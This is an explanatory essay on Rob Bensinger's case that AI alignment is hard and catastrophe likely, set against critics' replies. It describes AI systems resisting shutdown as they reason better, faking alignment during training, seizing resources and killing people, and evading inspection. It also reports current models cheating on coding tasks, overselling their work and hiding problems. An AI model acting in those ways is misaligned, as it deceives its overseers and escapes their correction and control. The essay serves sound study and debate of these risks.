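# Rob Bensinger on the difficulty of AI alignment and the probability of catastrophe

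## Who is Rob Bensinger, and what did he argue about AI in the 2010s?

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that spent roughly two decades on technical research meant to make smarter-than-human AI safe and now warns governments and the public against building it. MIRI says he joined in 2013 and lists his research interests as value theory and the relationship between philosophy and psychology. He introduced himself on MIRI's blog as its Outreach Coordinator in mid-2015. He was Research Communications Manager by October 2016, when the staff took public questions in *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*.

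The position he defends comes largely from his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, who became its executive director in 2015. Bensinger explains it, edits writing about it and argues with its critics. His reading list for philosophically minded newcomers, *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk* (2013), has twenty numbered texts, sixteen of them by Yudkowsky. In replies below the list that are almost certainly his, he gave four aims for a section on unsolved problems. One was to "intimidate", by which he meant making armchair philosophers less sure that they could dismiss the arguments without studying them. Years later, he wrote most of an essay for the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, based on Soares's notes.

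Bensinger's opinions are easy to confuse with other people's. On LessWrong, the forum where many of his essays appeared, he has a standing disclaimer that his posts give his own views and not necessarily his employer's, "Though we agree about an awful lot." But most of his 2015 arguments appeared on MIRI's own blog, where "we" usually means the institute, so the places where he switches to "I" help distinguish his own views.

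### The terms of the argument

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The everyday version of the problem is a program that efficiently does something its programmers did not intend. In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), Bensinger gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 when its defective algorithms made millions of automated decisions in forty-five minutes.

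Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason across many fields. Deep Blue, the program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, was not an AGI because it could only play chess. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of the future's value, for instance if a few people survived but never regained control over what happened to them.

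Instrumental convergence is the claim that the same steps, such as gaining resources and removing threats, serve most ambitious goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set off the public debate that Bensinger joined, imagined a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. It could calculate more digits if it had more hardware and if nobody could switch it off. Bensinger used this idea to answer the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had objected that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Bensinger agreed with Pinker about final goals, but argued that two machines with unrelated final goals can still arrive at similar plans, because both need energy and materials and both do worse if somebody interferes.

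### Understanding a wish and being moved by it

In 2013, Bensinger made an argument that people still dispute. He was responding to the claim that a superintelligent machine could not cause a disaster by accident, so making AI safe takes little more than asking. The reasoning, which sounds airtight at first, starts by supposing that someone tells such a machine to fulfil human wishes and the result is a disaster. If the machine misunderstood or was too weak to deliver, it was not superintelligent, and if it hated us, somebody must have built the hatred in.

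The AI researcher Richard Loosemore had made a sharper version of this argument. He argued that a machine confused enough to take "maximize human pleasure" as an order to put everyone on a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else. It would not know, for example, that a huge current would fry its own circuits, so he concluded that it would never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

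Bensinger replied that the list of possibilities omits a machine that understands exactly what the person meant but bases its decisions on something else. A planning system predicts the results of the actions open to it, scores those results by some criterion, and takes the action with the best score. Knowledge improves the predictions but does not change the criterion. What the machine learns about human wishes therefore becomes part of its picture of the world and helps it predict what humans will do. If the criterion counts paperclips, a clever enough machine will know that its makers would be horrified and will still go on making paperclips. It follows its code exactly, but the code does not capture what the programmers meant.

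Bensinger had several objections to the obvious fix of making "do what we mean" the criterion. He argued that there may be no single procedure for working out what someone means from the state of their brain; "meaning" could be thousands of separate problems. Working out what people mean may also require a theory of what they value, in which case going through meaning saves no work. Even a machine that understood its instructions could misjudge how a responsible person would carry them out.

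His main objection, though, was that programmers must choose the AI's goal before there is a superintelligence to consult about what they really mean. They write a much simpler program, the "seed", which then improves itself. An instruction like "once you are clever enough to understand human values, adopt them" still has to be coded into the seed as a set of signs for recognising human values. If one of those signs is slightly wrong, the program will develop the wrong goal. It may later understand the mistake better than its makers did, but that understanding won't give it a reason to correct the mistake.

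Loosemore's best point was to ask why a machine should get electricity right and values wrong. Bensinger answered that mistakes about electricity are more likely to be corrected. A program that is wrong about electricity fails and somebody notices, while a program with slightly wrong values need not fail at anything it is trying to do. Intelligence also helps with nearly every goal, so a self-improving machine with a flawed design will probably keep its intelligence, but goodness helps with hardly any. He thought a half-good machine that edits its own motives is at least as likely to end up 40% good as 60%. Far more people were also working on AGI than on making it safe.

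Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made a related case in a review of Bostrom's book. A machine that could manipulate people would need a good grasp of what they consider moral, and Davis saw no technical difficulty in then getting it to follow that morality. He thought ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, certainly no harder than computer vision, which the builders of an AGI would have to solve anyway. Bensinger replied early in 2015, in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. He wrote that a person can come to understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them, and so can a machine. He also argued that the builders might not need to solve vision themselves, because a blind AGI could do it for them. Anyone can check whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but there is no such check for ethics because people disagree about the answers.

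Davis had also suggested that the machine model what an admired person from the past, such as Gandhi, would want it to do, and then do that. Bensinger found the choice of a dead person interesting, since a person at a fixed point in the past is at least a target that doesn't change. But programmers who write this rule before the machine is clever must define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves, and will make mistakes. If they wait and ask the clever machine for the definitions, they need a reason to trust its answer, and they won't have one until they have already solved a good part of the problem.

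Large language models have most weakened the part of Bensinger's 2013 argument about the order of events. He was writing about goals that programmers spell out in code, inside a seed AI too simple to understand ordinary speech. A language model first learns a broad command of language, including how people talk about right and wrong, and developers then train it to act on requests. They can therefore appeal to a concept the model already has, an option Bensinger did not allow for. His distinction between modelling a motive and having it still holds, because it does not depend on how the machine is built. But it shows only that a system can model a motive without having it, and the 2013 argument cannot settle whether systems trained on human writing will do so.

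### Indifference and speed

Two other famous critics thought the whole worry rested on a confusion about minds. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that AI would be a tool and not a threat, because nobody was close to making a machine human enough to be malevolent. The philosopher John Searle held that a machine without consciousness has no motives, so it cannot set out to destroy anyone.

Bensinger set aside the question of consciousness in his reply, which MIRI published in January 2015. He asked readers to imagine being trapped on a giant chessboard with a robotic knight, controlled by Deep Blue, that will crush them if they lose. They would care about which outcomes the program promotes and how good it is at promoting them, and much less about whether it truly "plays" chess. Talk of a machine's goals and beliefs is shorthand for this, and the argument does not depend on the shorthand.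 He did not rule out that an AGI might be conscious, which would give people a reason to care about its welfare but would not obviously change what it was likely to do to them.

Bensinger argued that AI could endanger people through indifference. An invasive species drives its competitors to extinction without hating them, just by being good at seizing limited resources. To explain how AI could cause similar harm, he quoted Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook. A system that optimises a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. This is because even a tiny gain in the objective outweighs any loss in the variables it omits. If people care about one of those variables, the result can be terrible even when the system achieves its objective perfectly.

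This shows that a machine can be dangerous without being malicious, but not that people would be unable to stop it. Knight Capital's losses, after all, ended after forty-five minutes. Bensinger acknowledged that Bostrom's case needs the further assumption that the flaw in the code would not also cripple the machine.

Bensinger thought people might fail to stop such an AI mainly because of its speed. Davis had pointed out that elephants have larger brains than mice without being superintelligent next to them, and that running faster only saves time. Bensinger replied on the MIRI blog that saving time is enough. Bostrom had noted that transistors already switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire. A community of artificial scientists no better than human ones, but a million times faster, could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. But thinking is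 only part of science. Bensinger conceded in a note that if a discovery requires a new particle accelerator, somebody has to build it, and humans would then find it easier to keep watch. He thought it reckless to count on such obstacles. He didn't estimate in that post how long a self-improving AI might take to reach superintelligence, but asked whether it would be decades, months or hours. In his 2013 comments under *Engaging First Introductions to AI Risk*, he had called a "hard" (very rapid) takeoff significantly likelier than a slow one.

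### How hard, how soon, and what research could do

Bensinger was cautious about when AGI would arrive, and he spent more effort criticizing other people's confidence than expressing any of his own. The MIRI post of January 2015 cites a 2013 survey of highly cited AI researchers, whose median answers gave a 10% chance of AI that could do most human jobs by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought those dates tended to be too early. Bensinger criticized Brooks for telling everyone to relax after calling all such forecasts guesswork. He argued that someone in 1850 had good reason to doubt that powered flight would come within sixty years, but no good reason to be sure that it was centuries away. People thinking about AGI might be in the position of someone in 1850 or someone in 1750, and they could not tell which. By August he was writing, with the institutional "we", that AGI would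 come "possibly in the next few decades, and quite plausibly during this century".

He was firmer about the difficulty, writing in January that reliable AGI was likely to be much harder to build than AGI. For this reason he favored starting work early regardless of when AGI would arrive, because learning that AGI was 200 years away would be little comfort if safe AGI was 250 years away.

Bensinger's clearest statement of how likely he thought disaster was is in MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), a post from August of that year. He was writing for effective altruists, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, and he wanted to correct the common impression that MIRI worried about a tiny chance of an enormous loss. If the risk were very unlikely, he said, MIRI would put it behind other urgent research. The post calls the risk "high-probability if we do nothing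 to avert it". Soares and Bensinger shared the writing of that summer's series of posts, according to the newsletter in the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI News* (2015), but the "I" in this one is Bensinger's. Writing in the first person, he added that catastrophe was highly probable if AI research stayed on its current course, but not necessarily if the field made alignment one of its main concerns. He summed up AI disasters as "neither unlikely nor unavoidable".

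Little else is on record. He put no number on "high", which a reader could take to mean 40% or 90%. But his wording does show that in 2015 he treated the outcome as depending heavily on what researchers chose to do next.

He had modest short-term hopes for that research. In MIRI's *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), he followed Soares in dividing AI problems into those where people know the answer in principle but lack a practical method, and those too vague for anyone to say what an answer would look like. Success for MIRI meant moving important problems out of the vague group. He expected other groups to build on the results, and compared the work to saving part of each month's pay for a child's education. The field was tiny, and MIRI was the only organisation he knew of that even claimed to specialise in early technical work on alignment. Its share of a new $7 million round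 of AI safety grants included a project grant of $83,000 a year for three years.

MIRI also deliberately avoided safety research on the AI systems of the day. Bensinger said that such work was more crowded and would probably happen with or without MIRI, whereas hardly anyone was studying the basic principles of general reasoning. He acknowledged that MIRI's results therefore often had no direct practical use. By October 2016, however, half of MIRI's research team had started on a separate agenda built around machine learning, according to *Ask MIRI Anything (AMA)*.

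## Why does he think current methods will not align superhuman AI?

In 2013 Bensinger pictured programmers writing a goal into code, but by 2023 developers were training large neural networks whose goals nobody had written. He made his case against these newer methods in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a list of ten reasons posted in April 2023. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had wanted an alternative to Yudkowsky's longer and more technical list. MIRI carries Bensinger's list on its website, but he wrote that it gives his own views, not necessarily Yudkowsky's. Three of the reasons concern how far AI will outperform humans, how soon it will arrive, and how little anyone is doing about it. The other seven are about alignment and start from a thought experiment.

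### A random plan that works

Bensinger defines a plan as a sequence of actions that pushes the world toward some state that is hard to reach. He imagines drawing one at random from all the plans that could be written in a formal language, with short plans more likely to be drawn than long ones. All we know about the plan is that carrying it out will achieve some technological feat far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a detailed software copy of a human brain at high speed. He claims that pressing a button to execute this plan would very probably kill everyone.

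We required only that the plan achieve whole-brain emulation, and Bensinger thinks the vast majority of plans that do would leave no one alive. Whole-brain emulation is hard, so a successful plan has to develop a lot of knowledge and technology along the way, enough to do plenty of other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes steps for collecting resources and removing threats, which is another instance of instrumental convergence. People are an obstacle to both, because our bodies, food, water, air and sunlight are useful for other things, and we might build a rival superintelligence with a different plan.

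He told the story this way because he thinks people wrongly trace the danger to something murky about "agents" or self-awareness, when it lies in the task. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to an early version on Twitter because agents that try to achieve goals were exactly what worried him. The distinction affects one popular safety measure, which is to confine the AI and let it only give advice. This could contain a danger in the machine itself, but not one in the plan, because the humans who follow the advice would carry out the plan themselves.

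One commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubted that most of the plans drawn at random in its thought experiment would be lethal. Shorter plans are more likely to be drawn, and a plan that takes over the world on its way to emulating a brain may well be longer than one that doesn't. Suppose each extra binary digit halves a plan's chances, as is common in such setups. A takeover plan 20 digits longer is then about a million times less likely to be drawn, so there would have to be a million times as many such plans to compensate. Seizing resources makes a plan more likely to succeed, but the thought experiment already assumes success, so this advantage matters only if something is choosing plans for their chance of working.

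This is a good objection to the thought experiment as stated. It weakens Bensinger's conclusion less, because developers do select AI systems for success. But a system might also take the first plan that looks good enough, so, as the commenter pointed out, how a given AI chooses is an empirical question.

Another commenter called the argument mostly circular. The shortest working plan might just be "run this program and do what it says", where the program is a superintelligence. In that case, the argument that AI is dangerous depends on assuming a dangerous AI. Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to the explanation of how the plan kills people. He is right that the plan would still kill them, but if most of the lethal plans are like this, we can learn little from them about the plans of an AI that people have trained and tested.

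### From random plans to trained networks

The thought experiment matters only if real AI systems produce plans of this kind. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values. Training repeatedly makes small changes to those values to improve the network's score on some task. Developers choose the task and the scoring, but not how the network achieves its score, and many different internal arrangements could achieve the same one. Bensinger describes this as building powerful search processes, and he expects what they find to resemble a random plan more than the work of a civilization of John von Neumanns (the mathematician he regularly uses as an example of human genius).

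He concedes in a footnote that neither is a good approximation of a neural network. His point is that we normally feel safe around plans because they are weak or because they come from human brains, which share a psychology. He expects AI to become strong without having that psychology.

He also distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. It may produce a system that only acts as if it were pursuing the intended task. And even if the system does pursue the task, he thinks pursuing most desirable-sounding goals to the limit would kill people.

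Bensinger argued that a language model can learn from human writing without becoming humanlike, just as a program can model clouds without being a cloud. He was unsure whether such models could ever invent something like whole-brain emulation, but he expected any that could to be complex, alien processes that happen to be good at imitation. He also thought that raising an AI like a child would not make it decent, because human decency depends on a lot of specific machinery in the brain. Developers would have to copy that machinery in detail or invent some other kind that is safe for different reasons.

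A commenter suggested getting round this by asking the model how a human would do the task and following that plan. Such plans would certainly differ from the random ones. But no human has yet invented whole-brain emulation, so the model would be predicting something unlike anything in its training. Bensinger thinks the same problem applies to nearly everything people want from an AI scientist.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who was then far more optimistic than Bensinger, rejected the comparison with random sampling. He called Bensinger's intuition about training "wildly wrong", because training does not pick at random from all the networks that score well. He also argued that the human case counts against Bensinger, since evolution searched for brains and brains search for plans, yet human plans do not look random. He argued that current AI had converged on much the same principles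 as the brain, learning mostly from prediction and a little from reinforcement. He thought Bensinger had simply assumed that training favours dangerous plans.

Several commenters answered that "random" never meant "every network equally likely". Bensinger had weighted his plans by length, which is a bias towards simplicity. One commenter added that training gives results quite similar to repeatedly giving a network random values until it happens to score well. Pope replied that this makes the claim too easy to make, since any process can be described as random sampling with some bias. He said that to show doom is likely, Bensinger would have to say what the bias is and how it differs from the bias in human learning.

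Pope argued that differences between brains and networks don't by themselves imply alien values. People's brains also differ, sometimes drastically, without giving them utterly alien values, and training on human data probably makes networks learn in somewhat more human ways. His argument was the stronger one here, because calling something "random" means very little until somebody specifies the odds. But he saw only a small or moderate advantage for the view that brains and networks converge, and he thought the implications for alignment were unclear. Even a commenter who called language models "extremely human" agreed that two minds could share the same picture of the world and still want to kill each other.

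### Training behaviour without seeing goals

Bensinger's ninth and tenth reasons are that developers can't look inside a network and check what it is aiming at. If they could, much of the above would matter less. Training rewards imperfect substitutes for what developers want, and some of the behaviour that matters most is unavailable for training. For example, nobody can train a powerful AI not to kill people by showing it real cases in which it has killed people.

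His list of missing inspection abilities is specific. Suppose an AI is designing nanotechnology. He wants its developers to be able to verify that it

- is thinking only about one particular room;
- represents the intended goal internally, and directs its efforts at that representation;
- plans only so far ahead, and has certain limits on its abilities;
- cannot think about humans, or about other systems that pursue goals.

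He saw no obvious route to any of this with opaque networks, even with unlimited time to pursue the concrete research directions then available. One commenter pointed out that people could already add a concept, such as an animation style, to an image model in under an hour. Another replied that this is progress but doesn't reveal how the network works.

Bensinger returned to this subject in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction for general readers. He was its main writer, but it presents the institute's position. The most important alignment technique of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that human raters would score highly. This rewards flattery even when the raters understand the answers, and it fails when they can't. For example, raters might think a superhuman engineer's design is excellent without knowing what it would do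 in ten years.

MIRI also argues that training can leave a system with goals that only correlated with the intended one during training. Natural selection favored only the passing on of genes, but it left humans with a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste was a fairly reliable guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Inspection tools wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because developers who throw out every model that shows dangerous thoughts may end up with models whose dangerous thoughts are harder to detect.

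Bensinger's sixth reason is that nobody knows how to do alignment, or has a much better idea than ten years earlier. He relies on Soares, who said alignment looked hard to him mainly because he had tried it. For example, MIRI's researchers looked for a formula describing an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to get itself shut down, and they never found a coherent one.

He also thinks people should start out pessimistic about any complex, safety-critical software, even when it doesn't involve superintelligence. In computer security, robust versions of a program come much later than versions that merely work, because making software robust means anticipating failures nobody has seen. The problem is worse for neural networks, because they resemble undocumented spaghetti code and their developers are racing less careful rivals.

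Pope, arguing with Yudkowsky, rejected the comparison with security. He said that most fields are not like security, that nobody raises children with a security mindset, and that a network in training faces no adversary comparable to the attackers a secure program must withstand. That is a fair description of ordinary training, but not if the network is trying to get past its developers' tests. The dispute is about whether training produces such networks.

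### The argument in numbered premises

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a canonical version of the case, with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger replied in May 2023 with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. The title is a warning: he says people actually reach this view by adding up many lines of evidence. The argument concerns STEM-level AGI, meaning AI able to match smart humans across the hard sciences. "Early" means within five years of the moment when a developer correctly realises it could build one within a year. He offers the first three premises as "strong defaults":

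1. Without alignment breakthroughs, STEM-level AGIs that understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake will want to kill everyone if they can.
2. Without alignment breakthroughs, STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
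4. If those three premises hold, and breakthroughs very probably won't come first, early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill everyone.
5. Breakthroughs very probably won't come first.

Bensinger says the case rests mostly on alignment and deployment being difficult, or "weird and novel", and not on strong claims about society, so it depends mainly on the first two premises, though he does not rank them. The second matters most for current methods, because the first applies only to systems that do not value human survival. If developers can reliably instil that value, the argument fails.

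Bensinger thinks it is nearly impossible to give one of the first STEM-level AGIs all of our core values. Developers could instead try to instil just enough of them to prevent disasters, but he expects this to need breakthroughs too. He even thinks a system would be more likely to be safe if it did not represent humans internally.

One commenter disputed the first premise, arguing that an AI without human values would be indifferent to people and would want them dead only if it were confident it could replace everything they do to keep it running. Bensinger's wording partly allows for this. He claims only that such a system would take a "sufficiently cheap and reliable" chance to kill everyone, so the commenter's doubt is about how soon an AI would have such a chance.

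Bensinger calls the fourth premise fairly obvious, but a conclusion that depends on several strong defaults can be weaker than any one of them. If each of the first three premises held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would hold only about 73% of the time. He acknowledges the problem and says he could restate the argument in probabilities, but he did not do so in the version he gave Chalmers.

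### Could anything prove it wrong?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, think this style of argument cannot be tested. Their *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) responds to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, not to Bensinger, but he shares much of the view they attack. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems, not for a demonstration of a hostile superintelligence, and complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain every new result after the fact. If a colleague brings in homemade cookies, it is logically possible that they are poisoned, but nobody believes it without specific evidence.

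Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which contains nothing a person learns in life, while training directly adjusts every weight in the network. They think training is more like growing up in a culture that condemns lending at interest, where a child will predictably come to condemn it too. This is a strong reply to the junk-food analogy, but a weaker one to the worry about raters who cannot judge what they are rating.

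Bensinger had complained in 2023 about people who won't worry until experiments have shown the danger, an approach he called "a lethal sort of methodology" for smarter-than-human AI. If the first clear demonstration is a catastrophe, nobody will be around to learn from it. That is a good reason to take precautions before the evidence is in, but it doesn't justify the confidence in the theory that Barnett and colleagues are attacking.

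The record on predictions is mixed. In *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, Bensinger quotes Soares, a MIRI researcher, predicting that AI systems would improve on various measures of alignment before their abilities took off, creating a false sense of security. But optimists also expected well-behaved models, so good behaviour is only weak evidence for either view over the other. MIRI cites Sydney, the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as a glimpse of what lies beneath chatbots' polished behaviour. If Sydney counts as evidence for the theory, later chatbots that behave better should count at least a little against it.

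### How well do current models behave?

By 2026 there was a lot of good behaviour by AI models to explain. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the classic story about misalignment has been tested and proved wrong, because models have become better at following their developers' intent as developers have applied more reinforcement learning to smarter models. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models score better on several measures of alignment, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

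People who give the models harder work report different behavior. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they plainly haven't. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, especially where the results are hard to check. The evidence is largely one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which newer models have replaced.

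Yudkowsky and Soares count faults of this sort, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks, as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that every fault Yudkowsky and Soares list looks human rather than alien, and that such behaviour is rare. The claim about rarity is truer of everyday chat than of very hard tasks, where Redwood Research found extremely misleading output to be quite common.

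Barnett and his co-authors also point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. The company released models, saw what went wrong and patched the problems over successive versions, much as engineers made cars and planes safer. It did this without discovering a key solution to alignment. This progress counts against the view that current methods achieve nothing, but developers can patch only the faults they can see.

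Bensinger's ninth reason would lead us to expect cheating on coding tasks, since a system that learns from scores can learn to look successful, though such cheating is much less serious than trying to kill people. It also matters for a popular plan to avoid the problem he describes. *Alignment is not solved* proposes that humans only need to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as they are, whose work they can still read, and let it solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. MIRI considers it unsound to use unaligned AIs for this. The plan needs models that report honestly on difficult research, and Redwood Research found them least reliable at that.

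Tests on today's models can show whether a training method works on the tasks people try, and whether behaviour improves or worsens as models become more capable. So far the trend has mostly favoured the optimists, which is evidence against the idea that models become openly disobedient as they grow more capable. But no current test gives a system a real chance to seize power, so the tests can't show what it would do with one. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

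That comparison is strongest if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable in one step. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso, who doesn't expect such a step. He thinks developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because progress has been extremely smooth. If he is right, each generation of models will be a fairly good guide to the next.

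## Why does he expect AI abilities to jump ahead of alignment?

If AI progress stays as smooth as Garriga-Alonso expects, developers will have many chances to learn from their failures. Bensinger doubts they will get those chances, and his reasons involve three claims that people often treat as one. The first is that AI will pass quickly through the range of human ability. The second is that there will be a discontinuity, meaning a jump in ability much larger than expected from the preceding trend. The third is that an AI's abilities will carry over to new domains while its alignment will not, which Soares calls the "sharp left turn".

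Any of these can be true without the others. AI could overtake people quickly without any discontinuity, just as a smoothly accelerating car passes a cyclist in a second or two. An AI's alignment could also fail in new domains even if its abilities had grown steadily. Bensinger asserts outright that AI will overtake people quickly, as the first of his ten reasons in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. He thinks progress probably won't be steady all the way to superintelligence, but his argument for the danger doesn't depend on that. The sharp left turn is Soares's idea, though Bensinger helped write the essay about it, posted it on Soares's behalf, and cites it in his own list when he explains why alignment is hard.

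### Passing through the human range

Bensinger points out that human brains can do astrophysics, although none of our ancestors survived by being good at it. Brains evolved to solve other problems and happened to work on millions of new ones too. He expects something similar in AI, where a system that can do one hard science will have the basic machinery for all of them. The sciences are also more valuable together than separately, because a discovery in one field makes new work possible in others.

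He then argues that AI won't stay at the human level for long. He gives the example of DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo and its successors, which went from being unable to win a match against the worst professionals to being unbeatable by the best within about a year. He admits that the example isn't representative, but he thinks AI will overtake people at science in a similar way, because the human brain is so poor at it. People can barely multiply smallish numbers in their heads, while a machine could in principle hold thousands of mathematical structures in mind at once. Engineers can also optimise an AI directly for science, whereas evolution never optimised human brains for it.

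Software also scales with computing power. Training a network takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained an AI scientist probably has enough to run a great many copies of it.

Bensinger thinks any one of these advantages might be enough for AI to overtake humans quickly, so he calls rapid overtaking "disjunctive". A long stay at the human level is "conjunctive", because AI would have to avoid a decisive lead in speed, mathematics, use of hardware and everything else for long enough that society could adapt. For example, if five independent advantages each had a 30% chance of being enough, the chance that at least one was enough would be about 83%.

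But the advantages aren't independent, and a sceptic can use the same kind of argument to predict slow progress. One commenter listed things that could hold an AI back, including energy, capital, robotics, regulation and knowledge that companies keep private. Another pointed out that if a centrifuge needs an hour, no amount of intelligence will make it finish sooner. Any one of these limits might be enough to keep AI science slow, so a slow outcome can also look disjunctive, depending on which factors you list.

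A third commenter objected that Bensinger had shown only that the limit on AI abilities is high, not that AI would approach it quickly. Physics would allow buildings far taller than today's 500 metres or so, the commenter argued, but nobody expects skyscrapers to jump to 50,000 metres. The objection is right about much of Bensinger's list, including everything about the weaknesses of brains. Only AlphaGo and the low cost of running copies bear on speed, and neither shows how fast an AI could do experiments.

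### How quick is "quickly"?

In the comments under the post, Bensinger debated a commenter who broadly shared the views of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and the best-known defender of the view that AI progress will be smooth. The commenter thought AI might pass through the whole range of human ability in a few years, but steadily. The commenter's reasoning was that progress on a very general task averages over many separate skills, so sudden jumps in one tend to have little effect on the overall pace.

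Bensinger replied that a few years still counts as "very soon". He mainly meant that "we won't have decades" with STEM-level AGI, not that people would have no time at all. Two and a half years before any system could destroy the world would hardly change his estimate of the danger. Six years would start to feel like a real improvement to him, although by then more companies would have the technology and competition would leave less time for safety. This claim is much weaker than "immediately" in his headline suggests. The commenter accepted it but thought the difference between a month and several years mattered enormously for what alignment researchers should do now.

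Bensinger also thought that he and Christiano disagreed less about this stage than people assumed. He read Christiano as expecting decades between GPT-4 and AI that matches human scientists, with superintelligence soon after. The commenter attributed a shorter timeline to Christiano, with a median of twenty years, and about a 15% chance by the end of the decade, for a feat on the scale of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy.

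### The argument about precedents

Bensinger debated discontinuities in September 2021, in a long online discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky and several others. Christiano's side pointed to the history of technology, in which inventions usually start out bad and change the world only after many people have spent a lot of money improving them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew, but airlines came decades later. On this view, AI had already had its Wright brothers moment, perhaps with AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, and further progress would come as the industry grew.

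Bensinger found this baffling as an argument about AGI. Suppose an alien had told people in 1800 that new physics would one day let them build a bomb able to destroy a city. To guess whether the bomb might destroy even more, they should have done what rough physics they could and mostly ignored the record of steam engines and telescopes. AGI also has a closer precedent, since general intelligence has already taken over the world once. He compared worrying about the average technology at that point to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books.

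The researcher Rohin Shah agreed that new physics would change the estimate, but asked what in AI corresponded to it. He argued that if AGI is just existing AI scaled up, there is no reason for anything special to happen at the human level, and he would start with a probability of around 5% for a huge jump. Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, added that he didn't see how to accept Bensinger's reasoning without also believing a great many startups that promise to transform their industries.

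A reader then checked 50 technologies and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity, far more than 5%. Shah answered that a jump somewhere in a technology's history is much more likely than a jump at one particular point, and the dispute was about the point where AI reaches human ability.

In 2021, Bensinger argued only that the examples of boats and bridges didn't justify calling a sudden jump in AI abilities "bonkers". He didn't claim that a jump was likely, and he conceded that detailed facts about brains and about GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, might justify expecting smooth progress. I think he was right about this, but whether to expect a jump then depends entirely on how AGI gets built.

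### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues goals that its operators describe in plain English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and gives good answers to moral questions, so the company concludes that alignment was easy.

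Then the AI starts to work well in domains far outside its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. Soares thinks its abilities will carry over because feedback from the world keeps correcting them. An AI can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately from many different tasks, and once it has learned some of them it tends to learn the rest, which he compares to falling into a well. But an AI can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal, and nothing comparable pulls its goals towards the ones its developers wanted.

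Getting better at thinking may even undo a system's earlier training. A system that let its operators shut it down out of something like habit can work out, once it reasons better, that being switched off would stop it achieving anything. Soares's precedent, like MIRI's junk-food example, comes from evolution. When humans became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they invented condoms rather than adopting fitness as a goal.

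The sharp left turn Soares describes could come from an AI rewriting its own code, but it doesn't have to. Humans left chimpanzees far behind without being able to redesign their brains. Soares doesn't argue at length that the turn will come. He mentions the usual objections only briefly, and his follow-up, which Bensinger edited, is mostly about why existing research neglects the problem. He said he might change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence, or if he saw AI pass certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. But he couldn't name the thresholds in advance, which makes it hard to hold him to this.

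### Was the human jump about culture?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains the human precedent differently. Animals learn all their lives, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, so a species improves only as fast as its genes change. Humans began to pass on what they had learned. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second over a twenty-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates for each step evolution takes. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning reaches the next generation, culture changes roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

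On this account, brains improved gradually, and the sudden jump came from removing a bottleneck. AI training has no such bottleneck, because developers already use most of their computing power to train one big network and don't discard billions of steps of learning after each small adjustment. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution to studying the safety record of a car company that used landmines as hubcaps.

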